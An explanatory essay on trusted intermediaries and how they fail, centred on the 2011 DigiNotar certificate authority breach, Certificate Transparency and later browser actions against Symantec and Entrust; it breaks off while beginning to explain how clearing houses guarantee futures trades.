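# Trusted third parties that failed or became systemic risks

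## What a trusted third party does and how it can fail

A trusted third party is an institution that two or more parties rely on because they cannot or will not rely on each other directly. Examples include banks that hold a deposit until a house sale goes through, auditors, clearing houses, and the companies that tell a web browser which site it has reached. Cryptographers use the term more narrowly. The glossary entry *Trusted Third Party*, from the US standards agency NIST, applies it to an outside party that clients trust "to perform certain services". Its example is the certificate authority, a company that issues digital certificates stating which encryption key belongs to which website. A relying party is anyone who acts on what a trusted third party says, holds or does.

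### Two strangers who want to trade

A weaver in one city has cloth to sell, and a merchant in another city, whom the weaver has never met, wants to buy it. If the merchant pays first, the weaver can keep the money and send rags. If the weaver ships first, the merchant can keep the cloth and pay nothing. In *The fundamental problem of exchange* (2000), the economic historian Avner Greif treats this as the basic difficulty of all trade. People must see that a deal would benefit them both, he writes, and they must be able to commit to their side of it.

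Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, model trade as a two-player game in which each trader either deals honestly or cheats. If both are honest, each earns 1. If both cheat, they earn nothing. If only one cheats, the cheat earns α, which is more than 1, and the honest partner loses β. Each trader does better by cheating whatever the other does, so in a single meeting both cheat and the gains from trade are lost.

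Repeated trade can keep traders honest, even if the same two people never meet again. Suppose everyone in a community of traders knows who cheated last time, and the next honest trader to meet a cheat cheats him in return. A cheat then gains α − 1 today but gives up 1 + β at the next meeting, where he loses β instead of earning 1. Let δ be the weight that traders give to the next meeting compared with today's; it is close to 1 if they trade often. Honesty is worthwhile as long as δ(1 + β) is at least α − 1. If δ(1 + β) is also at least β, it is worthwhile for a cheat to accept his punishment and return to good standing. With α = 2 and β = 1, both conditions hold once δ reaches one half.

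In a large community, it is impractical to tell everyone about every deal. Milgrom and colleagues argued that private judges at the medieval Champagne fairs made this unnecessary. A trader asked the judge about a partner's record before dealing, and a trader who had not asked could not bring a dispute to the judge afterwards. The judge had little power over a merchant from a distant town, but he could tell the merchant's future partners how he had behaved. Milgrom and colleagues also studied a danger this created, which is that a judge who controls reputations can threaten to give an honest trader a bad record unless the trader pays a bribe. Their system withstands some threats of this kind, but they did not try to cover them all.

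Historians dispute the medieval part of the story. Edwards and Ogilvie, in *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?*, found that public institutions enforced contracts at the fairs. Their finding would not change how the game works, but it suggests that an intermediary may owe much of its reliability to the public authority behind it.

### Five services

An intermediary can sell the weaver and the merchant five services. It can vouch for identity or facts, as certificate authorities and auditors do, confirming that the weaver is who he claims to be or that the cloth is wool. It can hold assets, as a custodian does, keeping the merchant's money safe until the cloth arrives. It can guarantee performance by paying the weaver with its own money if the merchant defaults. A clearing house does this for whole markets by becoming the buyer to every seller and the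 seller to every buyer. It can record who owns what and who owes whom. It can carry messages, such as the payment instructions banks send each other. Most real intermediaries sell more than one of these services, as would an AI system that settled deals between other software agents.

The harm an intermediary can do depends partly on how much its users entrust to it. The *Handbook of Applied Cryptography*, by Menezes, van Oorschot and Vanstone, calls an intermediary "unconditionally trusted" if its users trust it on all matters, which may include giving it their secret keys. An intermediary that issues a new key for every conversation is in this group and can read every message. A "functionally trusted" intermediary has no access to users' secrets, and users assume only that it is honest and fair. A certificate authority can work this way, stating which key belongs to whom without being able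 to read what people then send. This limits what a dishonest employee can learn, but it gives much less protection if someone steals the authority's signing key. The thief can then issue false certificates for everybody, which makes all communications insecure.

### The perfect go-between, and the hole in the design

In a short essay, *The God Protocols*, Szabo (1997) described a faultless intermediary. Nick Szabo, the computer scientist who designed bit gold, a forerunner of Bitcoin, imagined a deity who is on everybody's side. All the parties send their information to the deity, who works out the result correctly and sends it back. Nobody learns anything about the others beyond what they could infer from their own information and the result.

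Szabo argued that cryptography can come surprisingly close to this. In secure multiparty computation, several people's computers jointly run an agreed program on private inputs, and each person sees only the output. In his example, blind bargaining, Alice enters the most she will pay, Bob enters the least he will accept, and the program reports whether Alice's figure is higher without any broker seeing both figures. If hers is higher, a rule they chose beforehand can set the price, perhaps by splitting the difference.

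He listed three limits. The method was very slow, in some cases performing one arithmetic operation per network message. It also forces a trade-off between keeping inputs private, stopping anyone from gaining by learning the result first, and continuing to work when participants drop out or misbehave. The third limit, probably the most lasting, is that the program does only what its programmers specified, so it cannot replace a human intermediary who contributes knowledge or judgement. For example, a program that compares bids for cloth cannot determine whether the cloth is wool unless someone reliable enters that fact.

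Four years later, *Trusted Third Parties are Security Holes* (Szabo, 2001) made the case against real intermediaries more bluntly. Designers of security systems often write "a trusted third party" into a plan when they have run out of ideas, and Szabo argued that this creates a hole in the design that someone must later plug at great expense. He endorsed other researchers' suggestion to replace the verb "trusts" with "is vulnerable to", which makes a trusted third party someone who can hurt you.

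Szabo's main evidence was certificate authorities, one of which he had helped build. They charged several hundred dollars for a certificate, while the encryption software cost users a few dollars. He contrasted this with SSH, a tool for logging in to distant computers, whose designers left the same weakness unfixed: an impostor could step in at the first contact. Szabo knew of no case where someone had used this weakness to spy on an SSH user. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because logging in to a familiar machine is different from shopping on an unknown website.

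In the same essay, Szabo wrote that the economy depends on companies like Visa, which connect strangers into a common network. He did not want to abolish such intermediaries, but he advised estimating their costs and risks before relying on them. In a later essay, *Money, Blockchains, and Social Scalability*, he went further and wrote that no institution or technology can be fully trustless.

### Why people use intermediaries anyway

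An obvious objection to Szabo is that without intermediaries, the number of arrangements people need grows quickly. If every pair in a group of *n* people needs its own arrangement, the group needs *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Six people need 15, and a hundred traders need 4,950. If the hundred traders all deal through a hub, they need only 100. Each new trader then needs one link to the hub instead of a link to every existing trader.

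A clearing house similarly simplifies trading by letting each party settle only the difference between its purchases and its sales. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Reassessing the Costs and Benefits of Centrally Clearing the Australian Bond Market* (2023) examined one government bond on one day in 2021, when 20 parties made 64 trades in it. Settling the trades one by one meant 64 exchanges of cash for bonds, worth A$2.58 billion. A clearing house would reduce this to 18 settlements worth A$1.30 billion, one for each party except the two whose trades cancelled out exactly. The busiest party would go from 26 settlements to one. These figures slightly overstate the benefit because they assume that traders do no netting among themselves, and in practice some do. The bank also noted the drawback that everyone in the simpler network depends on the clearing house.

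The economist Eric Budish makes a more general argument about cost in *Trust at Scale* (2024), which compares the security of blockchains with that of a bank. Blockchains, the shared ledgers behind currencies such as Bitcoin, let anonymous computers maintain a record with no institution in charge. A bank robber has to get past the guards and also risks police reinforcements and prison, and the same police and courts protect thousands of other banks. A blockchain in its pure form has only the equivalent of guards. It must pay for enough of them at every moment to outweigh whatever an attacker could gain, so the cost rises in proportion to the sums at stake. Bitcoin has in recent years paid about $36 million a day for this protection. Budish allows that security becomes much cheaper if an attack would make the attacker's own specialised equipment worthless. But the equipment loses its value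 mainly if the currency collapses, in which case the people holding the currency lose money too.

Institutional trust has economies of scale. A courthouse or a good name costs a lot to establish, but extending it to one more user costs little. These economies are a strong reason for intermediaries to exist, and also a reason for a few of them to become very large.

### Five kinds of failure

Szabo's deity was safe from thieves, had no interests of its own, worked out every answer it gave, was always available and took orders from nobody. Real intermediaries can fall short in each of these ways.

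An outsider who breaches the intermediary gains its powers over all its users at once. In Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography*, a character called Trent hands out keys to everyone else, and an attacker who corrupts Trent compromises the whole network. If the intermediary stores long-term secrets, their theft exposes future messages and sometimes past ones, according to the Springer reference entry *Trusted Third Party*.

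Insiders can misuse what the firm holds without breaking in, because they already have access to it. The usual temptation is to treat customers' assets as the firm's own. The standard defence is segregation, which means keeping customers' assets separate from the firm's money, both legally and in the accounts.

An intermediary can also fail by issuing a certificate or signing an audit report about something it did not properly examine. Checking costs money, and a relying party usually cannot tell a careful statement from a careless one by looking at it. The problem is worse when the party being examined pays for the examination, as it often does.

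In a breakdown, an honest and well-guarded intermediary stops working, perhaps because its software is faulty or it has run out of money. Its users may then be unable to pay, trade or log in, even if they have done nothing wrong.

In the remaining kind of failure, an outside power such as a government orders the intermediary to freeze an account, expel a member or hand over its records, and the intermediary obeys. The government may say that the system is working as it should, but an expelled member who relied on the intermediary to be neutral may call it a failure.

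Capture is a slower process in which an intermediary or its supervisor comes to serve one party, or an outside power, instead of those it is meant to serve. It can lead to several of these failures.

### When one failure reaches everyone

A single point of failure is a component whose failure alone stops or corrupts everything that depends on it. Systemic risk is the risk that one institution's failure spreads to many others that did nothing wrong. In 2003, George Kaufman and Kenneth Scott described it as the risk that an entire system breaks down, visible when most or all of its parts move together. The Atlanta Fed's *What is systemic risk anyway* (2009) criticised that wording as imprecise, but the idea of parts failing together is useful here.

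An institution is too big to fail if its closure would do so much harm that authorities or users keep it going whatever it has done. Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, told the commission investigating the 2008 financial crisis that few governments will accept devastating economic costs when a rescue would cost less, Courthouse News reported. An institution can also reach this position through interconnectedness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Systemically Important or "Too Big to Fail" Financial Institutions* (2015), and even a fairly small firm can be an intermediary in a great many transactions.

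Expecting a rescue creates moral hazard, which means taking more risk because someone else will bear part of the loss. It affects relying parties as well as managers, because creditors who expect the government to protect them have less reason to monitor the firm. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) concluded in a 2021 evaluation that the reforms adopted after 2008 had reduced moral hazard and systemic risk from large banks, though some gaps remained.

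A small calculation shows why concentration matters even when the shared intermediary is no worse than the ones it replaces. In one arrangement, 100 users each rely on a separate intermediary, and each intermediary has an independent 1% chance of failing in a given year. In the other, all 100 users rely on a single intermediary with the same 1% chance of failing. A failure harms everyone who relies on the failed intermediary.

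| In a given year | 100 separate intermediaries | One shared intermediary |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of users harmed | 1 | 1 |
| Standard deviation | about 1 | about 10 |
| Chance that nobody suffers harm | about 37% | 99% |
| Chance that all 100 suffer harm | effectively zero (1 in 10²⁰⁰) | 1% |

The standard deviation measures how far the number harmed typically strays from its average. With separate intermediaries, it is the square root of 100 × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 1. With the shared one, the number harmed is either 0 or 100, so the standard deviation is the square root of 100² × 0.01 × 0.99, or just under 10. The shared arrangement looks better in almost every year, but over thirty years it has about a one in four chance of failing at least once and harming everyone.

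Each user faces a 1% risk in both arrangements, so no individual user has a reason to avoid the shared intermediary, and its lower costs are a reason to join. The arrangements differ only for the group, because the other 99 users can lend, insure or take over the work when one loses money, but help has to come from outside when all 100 lose it on the same day. A rescue by the authorities then comes to seem unavoidable.

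A large intermediary may be safer than a small one because it can afford better security, but it is also a more valuable target. To match the standard deviation of the separate intermediaries, it would have to be about a hundred times safer than each of them, failing roughly once in 10,000 years. Their standard deviation is that low only if they fail independently, and a hundred firms running the same software could all fail at the same time.

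## DigiNotar and the policing of certificate authorities

In the calculation above, a failed intermediary harms only its own users. In 2011, a failed certificate authority could do more damage, because it could harm people visiting websites that had never dealt with it. DigiNotar, a small Dutch authority that began in 1998 as a venture of notaries, is the best documented case. The intruder who took it over targeted users of Google, which was not a DigiNotar customer, and nearly all the victims were in Iran.

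### How a browser checks a certificate

When someone opens a bank's website, the bank's server sends a certificate, a small file containing the site's name, its public key, a serial number, a start and end date, and the signature of the authority that issued it. The matching private key stays on the bank's server. The browser compares the name with the address the user asked for, and the dates with the clock. It also makes the server use the private key on fresh data, which an impostor who has only copied the certificate can't do.

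The browser then checks whether to trust the authority's signature. An authority normally signs with an intermediate key, whose certificate is signed with a root key that the authority rarely uses. Browsers and operating systems come with a list of the roots their makers accept. If the browser can follow the signatures from the bank's certificate up to a root on the list, the certificate passes this check. In 2011, most browsers also used the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP) to check with the authority's server whether the certificate had been revoked.

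None of these steps checked whether the bank had chosen that authority. Hundreds of companies around the world were issuing certificates, as the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom wrote in *DigiNotar breach leads to grave security concerns* (2011). Browsers accepted a certificate for any site from any authority on the list, so each authority gave attackers another way in.

To use a false certificate, an attacker must also steer the victim's traffic to a machine that presents it. The attacker can then sit between the user and the real site and read everything they exchange, while the browser shows its usual sign of a secure connection.

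### Inside DigiNotar's network

The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and published two reports. *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach* (Prins, 2011) gave initial findings after less than a week's work. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) corrected some of them a year later, after the investigators had copied the disks of 265 machines.

The intruder (Fox-IT did not establish whether there was only one) got in on 17 June 2011 through public web servers running outdated software. Over the next twelve days the intruder moved into the office network, and on 1 July reached the segment that held the certificate servers. Those servers stood in a room behind a hand scanner, a PIN pad and a pair of interlocking doors. The electronic barriers were much weaker. DigiNotar had divided its network into 24 segments, but its firewall rules contained many exceptions.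 The certificate servers had no direct connection to the internet, so the intruder tunnelled to them through other compromised machines and worked on them by remote desktop.

All eight certificate servers were compromised. They belonged to a single Windows domain, so one stolen login was enough to access them all. Prins found that the password was weak enough to guess by brute force, and that the servers he examined had no antivirus software.

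DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a separate hardware module, and an employee had to activate each key with a smartcard and a PIN. But some servers had been signing lists of revoked certificates automatically, which they could do only if a key was already active. The intruder could therefore send signing requests to the module without stealing the keys. His first attempts, on 2 July, failed, and he succeeded on 10 July. DigiNotar could produce almost no records of when its staff had used the smartcards.

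Hoogstraaten and colleagues identified 531 rogue certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. The certificates covered Google, Facebook, Skype, Twitter, the anonymity network Tor, Microsoft's update service, and the CIA, Mossad and MI6. Investigators could not determine from the server logs how many more there were, because DigiNotar stored the logs on the same servers, where the intruder had full rights and had deleted or altered records. They also found serial numbers that matched no known certificate, including some on the server that issued certificates for the Dutch government. The software may also have been able to produce copies of genuine certificates that differed only in the key. Revoking the known bad certificates was not enough because nobody could tell which of the others were good.

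### Who noticed, and who kept quiet

DigiNotar discovered the problem itself on 19 July, when staff repaired a broken automatic test that compared issued certificates with the office records. The test found a mismatch. According to Prins, the company revoked 128 rogue certificates that day, 129 more on 21 July and another 75 on 27 July, for a total of 332 of the 531. An outside security firm reported on 27 July that the intruder had reached two of the certificate servers. On 28 July DigiNotar found that someone in Iran had been checking whether a rogue certificate was still valid.

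DigiNotar concluded that it had contained the incident and told neither the browser makers nor the government. According to *De zaak 'DigiNotar'* (Dirkx, 2012), a review by the Dutch government's audit service, the company's contract required it to report serious incidents to Logius, the government's digital services agency. Dirkx described DigiNotar's conduct as concealment.

One certificate that DigiNotar had missed covered every domain name ending in google.com. On 30 July someone tested it from an internet address also linked to the break-in, and on 4 August requests about it began arriving in large numbers. Between the first test and the evening of 29 August, DigiNotar's status server confirmed the certificate as good 654,313 times, to 298,140 internet addresses. DigiNotar had no record of issuing the certificate, but the standard at the time called for such servers to answer "good"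 for serial numbers they did not recognise.

About 95% of the requests came from Iran. Prins had first put the Iranian share of addresses above 99%. A sample of the rest were mainly proxies and other relays, which people in Iran could have been using to get around censorship. The number of addresses is only a rough guide to the number of victims, since many people can share one address and some older browsers never checked whether certificates had been revoked.

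Hoogstraaten and colleagues thought the attacker most likely redirected users by poisoning the domain name system, the internet's address book. Name servers store answers temporarily to save time, so an attacker who floods one with forged answers can make it send its users to the wrong machine until the stored answer expires. This would explain why the relays abroad were affected and why the traffic repeatedly surged and then suddenly dropped. Whoever ran the attack could have collected Google passwords, read stored email and reset the passwords of victims' other accounts. Several traces pointed to a perpetrator in Iran, including a signature that also appeared after a break-in that March at Comodo, another certificate authority. The published evidence does not show whether the Iranian state was involved.

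The attack came to light because Google's Chrome browser refused the false certificate, although DigiNotar was on its list of trusted roots. Chrome checked certificates for Google's sites against a built-in list of acceptable keys, a safeguard called pinning. A customer of the Iranian internet provider ParsOnline posted Chrome's warning on a Google forum on 27 or 28 August (the official chronologies differ by a day). Germany's government computer emergency team alerted its Dutch counterpart, GOVCERT, which contacted DigiNotar on 29 August. Most websites had no pinning, so an attacker who avoided Google's sites might have continued for much longer.

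DigiNotar's American owner, VASCO, played the matter down in *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), dated 30 August. VASCO said that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules and that its government business was "completely unaffected". It expected minimal impact, noting that DigiNotar had earned less than €100,000 from website certificates in the first half of the year.

### What the audits had covered

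DigiNotar had passed its audits. PricewaterhouseCoopers (2008) examined it under WebTrust, a set of criteria for certificate authorities. The report included the usual caution that controls can miss errors and fraud and that later changes might invalidate its conclusions. The most recent audit report was from March 2011, three months before the break-in.

The supervisors had relied almost entirely on these audits. Dirkx found that an accredited auditor did a full examination every three years and partial ones in between, always with notice. The supervisors paid little attention to whether the auditor had tested the technology or mainly read the management procedures. The telecoms regulator OPTA usually requested the audit report around August and had not yet asked for the one from March. Each body assumed that another had looked, as also happens in financial auditing. Van der Meulen (2013),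 in *DigiNotar*, lists the lack of oversight, low awareness of risk and the absence of a plan for limiting the damage among the weaknesses that turned a problem into a disaster.

### Why the Netherlands asked Microsoft to wait

Browser makers began blocking DigiNotar's certificates within a day or two of the news, but the Dutch government could not drop the small authority so easily. DigiNotar also issued certificates under PKIoverheid, the government's own scheme, which protected the national login system, vehicle registration and the land registry. Computers at tax offices, courts and companies used DigiNotar certificates to identify each other, with nobody present to click past a warning. The government had no list of which of its bodies used the certificates, or for what.

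The Dutch government at first believed that its own certificates were safe. DigiNotar told GOVCERT on 30 August that they were, and Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, continued to trust them for a few days because of Dutch assurances. On 2 September, Fox-IT reported that it could no longer rule out a compromise.

Ministers met that evening. After a conference call with VASCO's board, the state took over DigiNotar's certificate operations, and in the middle of the night the interior minister announced that the government no longer trusted the company. According to the justice inspectorate's *Evaluatie van de rijkscrisisorganisatie tijdens de DigiNotar-crisis*, the takeover was meant to move users to other authorities in an orderly way and to stop browser makers from rejecting every certificate under the Dutch state's root, whoever had issued it. Dirkx called the takeover a leap in the dark because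 its legal basis was not fully worked out.

Microsoft then announced that it would block all DigiNotar certificates in Windows, with an update planned for Tuesday 6 September. Officials feared that payments, court summonses, benefits, the population register and police systems would fail. They would lose the public's trust if they called the certificates safe and Microsoft blocked them anyway, but they might cause the breakdown themselves by calling the certificates unsafe.

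The Dutch government asked Microsoft for more time. Microsoft was reluctant, partly because it did not want to lag behind other companies that had already acted, but it agreed on Monday morning. Dutch users could choose to install the update, and the automatic version would follow a week later. Forstrom (2011) announced the delay in *More on Microsoft's response to the DigiNotar compromise* and attributed it to an explicit request from the Dutch government. Microsoft declined to issue a joint press release because it might look as if a third party was steering its security decisions.

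For that week, Dutch Windows users who did not install the update went on accepting certificates that the government no longer trusted. The gamble seems to have worked. Fox-IT found no proof of a false government certificate, and Dirkx saw no great damage to the continuity of services. But the users who bore the risk had no part in the agreement, and the week was barely enough time to replace the certificates. Lawyers alone had some 13,000 to replace, and the government sent seven teams of specialists to help municipalities.

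The authorities also had conflicting aims. The interior ministry was still managing its gradual migration when OPTA's *Besluit beëindiging registratie certificatiedienstverlener* (2011) ended DigiNotar's registration from noon on 14 September. This obliged the company to revoke all its qualified certificates, which are used for legally binding signatures. Affected parties, including other government bodies, took OPTA to court. DigiNotar filed for bankruptcy on 19 September, and a court in Haarlem declared it bankrupt the next day, as VASCO (2011) announced. The qualified and PKIoverheid certificates remained in force until 28 September, and the tax administration kept using some others after November, accepting a remaining risk it considered minimal.

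VASCO estimated its own losses at between $3.3 million and $4.8 million, before any claims. That was small compared with the harm from the breach, which exposed the email of perhaps 300,000 people and occupied a national government for a fortnight. A certificate authority bears only a fraction of the harm it can cause, so it has too little reason to spend money on security.

### Publishing every certificate

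The most important technical response was Certificate Transparency, which Ben Laurie, Adam Langley and Emilia Kasper of Google described in an experimental internet standard in 2013. Under it, authorities can still issue certificates for any website, but it is hard for them to do so in secret.

Before issuing a certificate, the authority sends a draft to several public logs. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to publishing the entry within a set period, typically 24 hours. The authority includes these timestamps in the finished certificate. A browser that enforces the system rejects any certificate without timestamps from logs it recognises. Chrome has required them for all new certificates since April 2018, and Apple since October of that year. Firefox did not require them on desktop computers until 2025.

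A log would be of little use if its operator could quietly delete an embarrassing entry, so the standard arranges entries in a structure called a Merkle tree. It uses a hash function *H*, which turns any input into a short fingerprint that changes completely if the input changes at all. For a log with four certificates *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the operator computes

*R* = *H*( *H*( *H*(*a*), *H*(*b*) ), *H*( *H*(*c*), *H*(*d*) ) )

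and signs the result *R*. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *H*(*d*) and *H*(*H*(*a*), *H*(*b*)). Anyone holding *c* can then recompute *R* and compare. The proof needs about log₂ *n* fingerprints for *n* entries, so 30 are enough for a log of a billion certificates. A similar proof shows that today's log contains all of yesterday's, in the same order. An operator who removes or changes an old entry can no longer produce it.

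Site owners, or monitoring services working for them, check the logs for certificates the owners did not order. If the system had existed in 2011, browsers that enforced the rule would have rejected the DigiNotar intruder's false Google certificate unless it carried timestamps. Getting those timestamps would have put the certificate in the public logs by about 11 July, more than three weeks before the mass interception began.

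The logs do not stop anyone from issuing a false certificate, and one with valid timestamps works until somebody notices it and gets it revoked. A dishonest log operator could show browsers one version of the list and site owners another, and they would discover this only by comparing signatures. Chrome reduces this danger by requiring timestamps from logs run by different operators. Much software other than browsers does not check for timestamps.

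Another remedy lets a site owner publish a record naming the authorities that may issue certificates for the site. Since 2017 authorities have had to check these records before issuing. This prevents honest mistakes, but an intruder who controls the authority's servers can skip the check. Pinning might have given better protection, and for a few years browsers offered it to any website. But a site that lost its pinned keys could lock out its own visitors, and Chrome withdrew the feature.

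### Symantec, which browsers could not drop overnight

Certificate Transparency soon exposed improper certificates from a much larger company. In September 2015 Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had not requested. Thawte, a brand of the American security firm Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said its staff had made it during testing, and at first reported 23 such test certificates. After Google pointed to more, Symantec found another 164 for other people's domains and 2,458 for unregistered domains. Google then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

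In January 2017 the researcher Andrew Ayer used the logs to find more certificates that Symantec had issued improperly. Symantec had let outside partners check applicants on its behalf and had not supervised them properly. In March, Google's engineers wrote that an inquiry that began with 127 certificates had grown to cover at least 30,000. Symantec called this exaggerated, since it had identified only 127 as wrongly issued. Both numbers can be right, because the larger one includes certificates that nobody could confirm had been properly checked, and most of those may well have been correct.

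Symantec's faults arguably justified its removal, but according to Google, Symantec certificates made up more than 30% of all valid ones in 2015. A browser that rejected them overnight would have shown warnings on a large part of the web. Users might have learned to click through the warnings or switched to a more lenient browser, and neither would have made them safer.

Google and Mozilla therefore worked out a timetable. From December 2017, another company had to issue certificates for Symantec's customers. In April 2018, Chrome stopped accepting Symantec certificates issued before June 2016, when the logging requirement took effect, and in October it rejected all certificates from Symantec's old systems. Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert, for $950 million in cash and a stake of about 30% in DigiCert. Mozilla postponed its last step because more than 1% of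 the million most popular websites had still not replaced their Symantec certificates.

DigiNotar was generally rejected less than a week after its public exposure, while Symantec had about 19 months. Part of the difference is justified, because a known intruder had used DigiNotar's certificates against real people and nobody showed anything similar for Symantec's. But size clearly mattered too. Symantec's customers and shareholders fared well, and the large authorities have presumably noticed.

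### Entrust and the use of a cut-off date

By the time browser makers stopped trusting Entrust, a long-established American authority, they had a gentler method. Google announced in June 2024 that Chrome would reject new Entrust certificates from a date that autumn, eventually 11 November, but would keep accepting older ones until they expired. Mozilla set a cut-off at the end of November. Website owners could wait until their next renewal to switch to another authority.

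Rejecting only an authority's new certificates depends on Certificate Transparency, because an authority writes the start date on its own certificates and can backdate them. The Chinese authority WoSign was caught doing this in 2016 to evade a ban on a weak algorithm. For Entrust, Chrome instead uses the timestamps from the transparency logs, which Entrust could not alter. The method would not have worked for DigiNotar, because its existing certificates were the problem.

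Entrust had not been broken into, but Google complained of years of rule violations, broken promises to improve and a lack of progress. In one case that spring, Entrust had issued more than 20,000 certificates with a required field missing and was unwilling to revoke them within the five days the rules allow, arguing that this would disrupt customers over a harmless defect. Entrust sold its public certificate business to another authority, Sectigo, in early 2025.

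Entrust's argument was not absurd, and browser makers have kept larger authorities that acted on similar reasoning. In 2020 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates, found that a software fault had affected about three million of them. It replaced and revoked 1.7 million by the deadline but deliberately left more than a million in place to avoid breaking websites. In July 2024 DigiCert had to revoke some 83,000 certificates within 24 hours because of a flaw in how it had checked domains. One customer, a health payments company, obtained a court order to stop it, and DigiCert gave operators of critical systems several extra days. There is an innocent explanation for the browser makers' leniency, since both authorities had disclosed their mistakes promptly and Let's Encrypt's certificates would have expired within 90 days anyway. But browser makers have never shown that they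 could do without Let's Encrypt, which makes that explanation less convincing.

### Shorter certificates

Browser makers have also been shortening how long certificates remain valid. Apple asked the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, to reduce the limit in stages, and the forum approved the plan in April 2025 with no votes against. A 200-day limit has applied since March 2026. DigiNotar's false Google certificate was valid for two years, until 9 July 2013, and the table shows when it would have expired under the newer limits.

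| Maximum lifetime | For certificates issued from | Expiry of a certificate issued on 10 July 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| 398 days | September 2020 | 11 August 2012 |
| 200 days | 15 March 2026 | 26 January 2012 |
| 100 days | 15 March 2027 | 18 October 2011 |
| 47 days | 15 March 2029 | 26 August 2011 |

Even the 47-day limit would have ended the interception only three days before revocation did. Short lifetimes help more when revocation fails, as it often does. Someone who controls a victim's connection can block the browser's OCSP revocation check, and most browsers connect anyway if they get no response. Fox-IT could count the victims in Iran only because the attacker had let these checks through. The checks also reveal which sites people visit, which Let's Encrypt gave as a reason for closing its OCSP service in August 2025. It now relies on published lists of revoked certificates and on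 short lifetimes, and it offers certificates that last six days.

Frequent renewal makes websites more dependent on the authority being available, and they must automate the work because nobody wants to replace certificates by hand every few weeks. A day-long outage at an authority is a nuisance when its certificates last a year but a serious problem when they last six days. But a site with automatic renewal can switch to another authority by changing a few settings, provided it has prepared for this. Easy switching would have helped the Dutch government in 2011 more than a larger or better-audited supplier.

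### Certificates that nobody was watching for

An episode in 2025 showed how much Certificate Transparency depends on people reading the logs. In September, a post on a Mozilla mailing list drew attention to certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of a widely used name service run by Cloudflare. Fina, a Croatian certificate authority, had issued twelve of them since February 2024 without Cloudflare's permission. Fina attributed this to internal testing, and Cloudflare found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

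The damage could not have spread far, because Microsoft's was the only main trust list that included Fina. Chrome, Firefox and Safari would have rejected the certificates. But the certificates had been in public logs, some for well over a year, and Cloudflare missed them even though they were for one of its best-known services. Cloudflare runs such logs and alerts its customers to new certificates, but it admitted that its monitoring did not cover certificates for IP addresses and produced too many alerts for staff to examine properly. A small business or a dissident newspaper would probably miss a false certificate too.

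### Supervisors nobody elected

The market has become more concentrated since Symantec's time. In 2025, W3Techs surveys found that Let's Encrypt served around 60% of websites with a known certificate authority, and GlobalSign about a fifth. Let's Encrypt has done a great deal of good by providing free certificates to small sites that would not pay for them. But if an intruder breached it as one breached DigiNotar, browser makers would have to choose between accepting certificates they could not trust and breaking more than half the web. Automatic renewal would reduce the disruption only if other authorities could take on hundreds of millions of sites at short notice, which nobody has tested.

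Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla run the main lists of trusted certificate authorities. Dirkx noted in 2012 that browser makers decide for themselves which authorities to accept, and that removing one has much the same effect as revoking all its certificates. They have since used this power more freely. In 2019 authorities voted down a proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes to about a year. A few months later Apple announced that its products would enforce the limit anyway, and everyone complied. In 2025 Google stopped accepting new certificates from Taiwan's Chunghwa Telecom and Hungary's Netlock, again for poor compliance rather than a breach.

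There is a good case for letting browser makers continue to police certificate authorities. They answer to users more directly than auditors do, because the authorities pay their own auditors. They also discuss most incidents in public. The official Dutch supervisors, by contrast, missed the problems at DigiNotar. After the breach, SCL's *The DigiNotar Case* raised the question of whether tighter supervision would be enough or licensing should replace the whole system. The system that followed was closer to licensing, with private companies granting the licences.

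The objection to browser makers policing certificate authorities is that nobody appointed them and no independent body hears appeals. Google is in an especially strong position because it makes the most popular browser, keeps that browser's trust list, runs several of the public certificate logs and owns a certificate authority that competes with those it judges. Anyone could check the evidence behind its cases against Symantec and Entrust, which is reassuring, but there is no guarantee that its future decisions will be as well supported.

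The European Union has tried to take back some control with a 2024 law that requires browsers to recognise website certificates from authorities approved by European governments and restricts the grounds on which browser makers can refuse them. Hundreds of security researchers objected to an earlier draft, warning that a government could use such an authority to spy on its citizens and that browsers would be unable to remove it. The final text allows browser makers to take precautionary measures when there are substantiated concerns about a security breach, but a pattern of sloppiness like Entrust's might not qualify.

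In 2011 DigiNotar knew for almost six weeks that an intruder had issued false certificates in its name, but did not tell the browser makers. In practice even governments now report to them. *TSP KPN Findings in 2025 ETSI Audit*, an incident report that the Dutch government's certificate scheme, PKIoverheid, filed in Mozilla's public tracker, describes a minor audit finding about an internal audit at a subcontractor.

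## The clearing house failures in Paris, Kuala Lumpur and Hong Kong

Unlike a certificate authority, which bears little of the harm it causes, a clearing house guarantees trades with its own money, so it starts losing money as soon as it misjudges a member. That should make it more careful, and *CCP failures* (2018), a note from the Bank for International Settlements, counts only three clearing house failures in fifty years. But in the best documented case, in Paris, having its own money at stake seems to have made the clearing house behave worse once it faced a large loss.

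### How a clearing house guarantees a trade

All three failures involved futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at an agreed price on a later date. A trader who has agreed to buy is "long" and gains if the price rises, while one who has agreed to sell is "short" and gains if it falls. Most traders cancel their position with an opposite trade before the date, so few contracts end with anyone delivering sugar or palm oil.

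A clearing house buys from every seller and sells to every buyer, so it has agreed to sell exactly as much as it has agreed to buy, at the same prices (a "matched book"). It gains on one contract whatever it loses on another, so price changes do not affect it as long as everyone pays. It deals only with its members, usually brokers and banks. If a broker's client fails to pay, the broker must pay instead, and the clearing house is at risk only if the broker cannot.

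The clearing house protects itself by collecting margin, which is collateral against losses on open positions. Members pay initial margin when they open a position, and the clearing house keeps it to cover losses from a large price move. Members whose positions have lost value also pay variation margin, usually every day, and the clearing house passes this on to members whose positions have gained.

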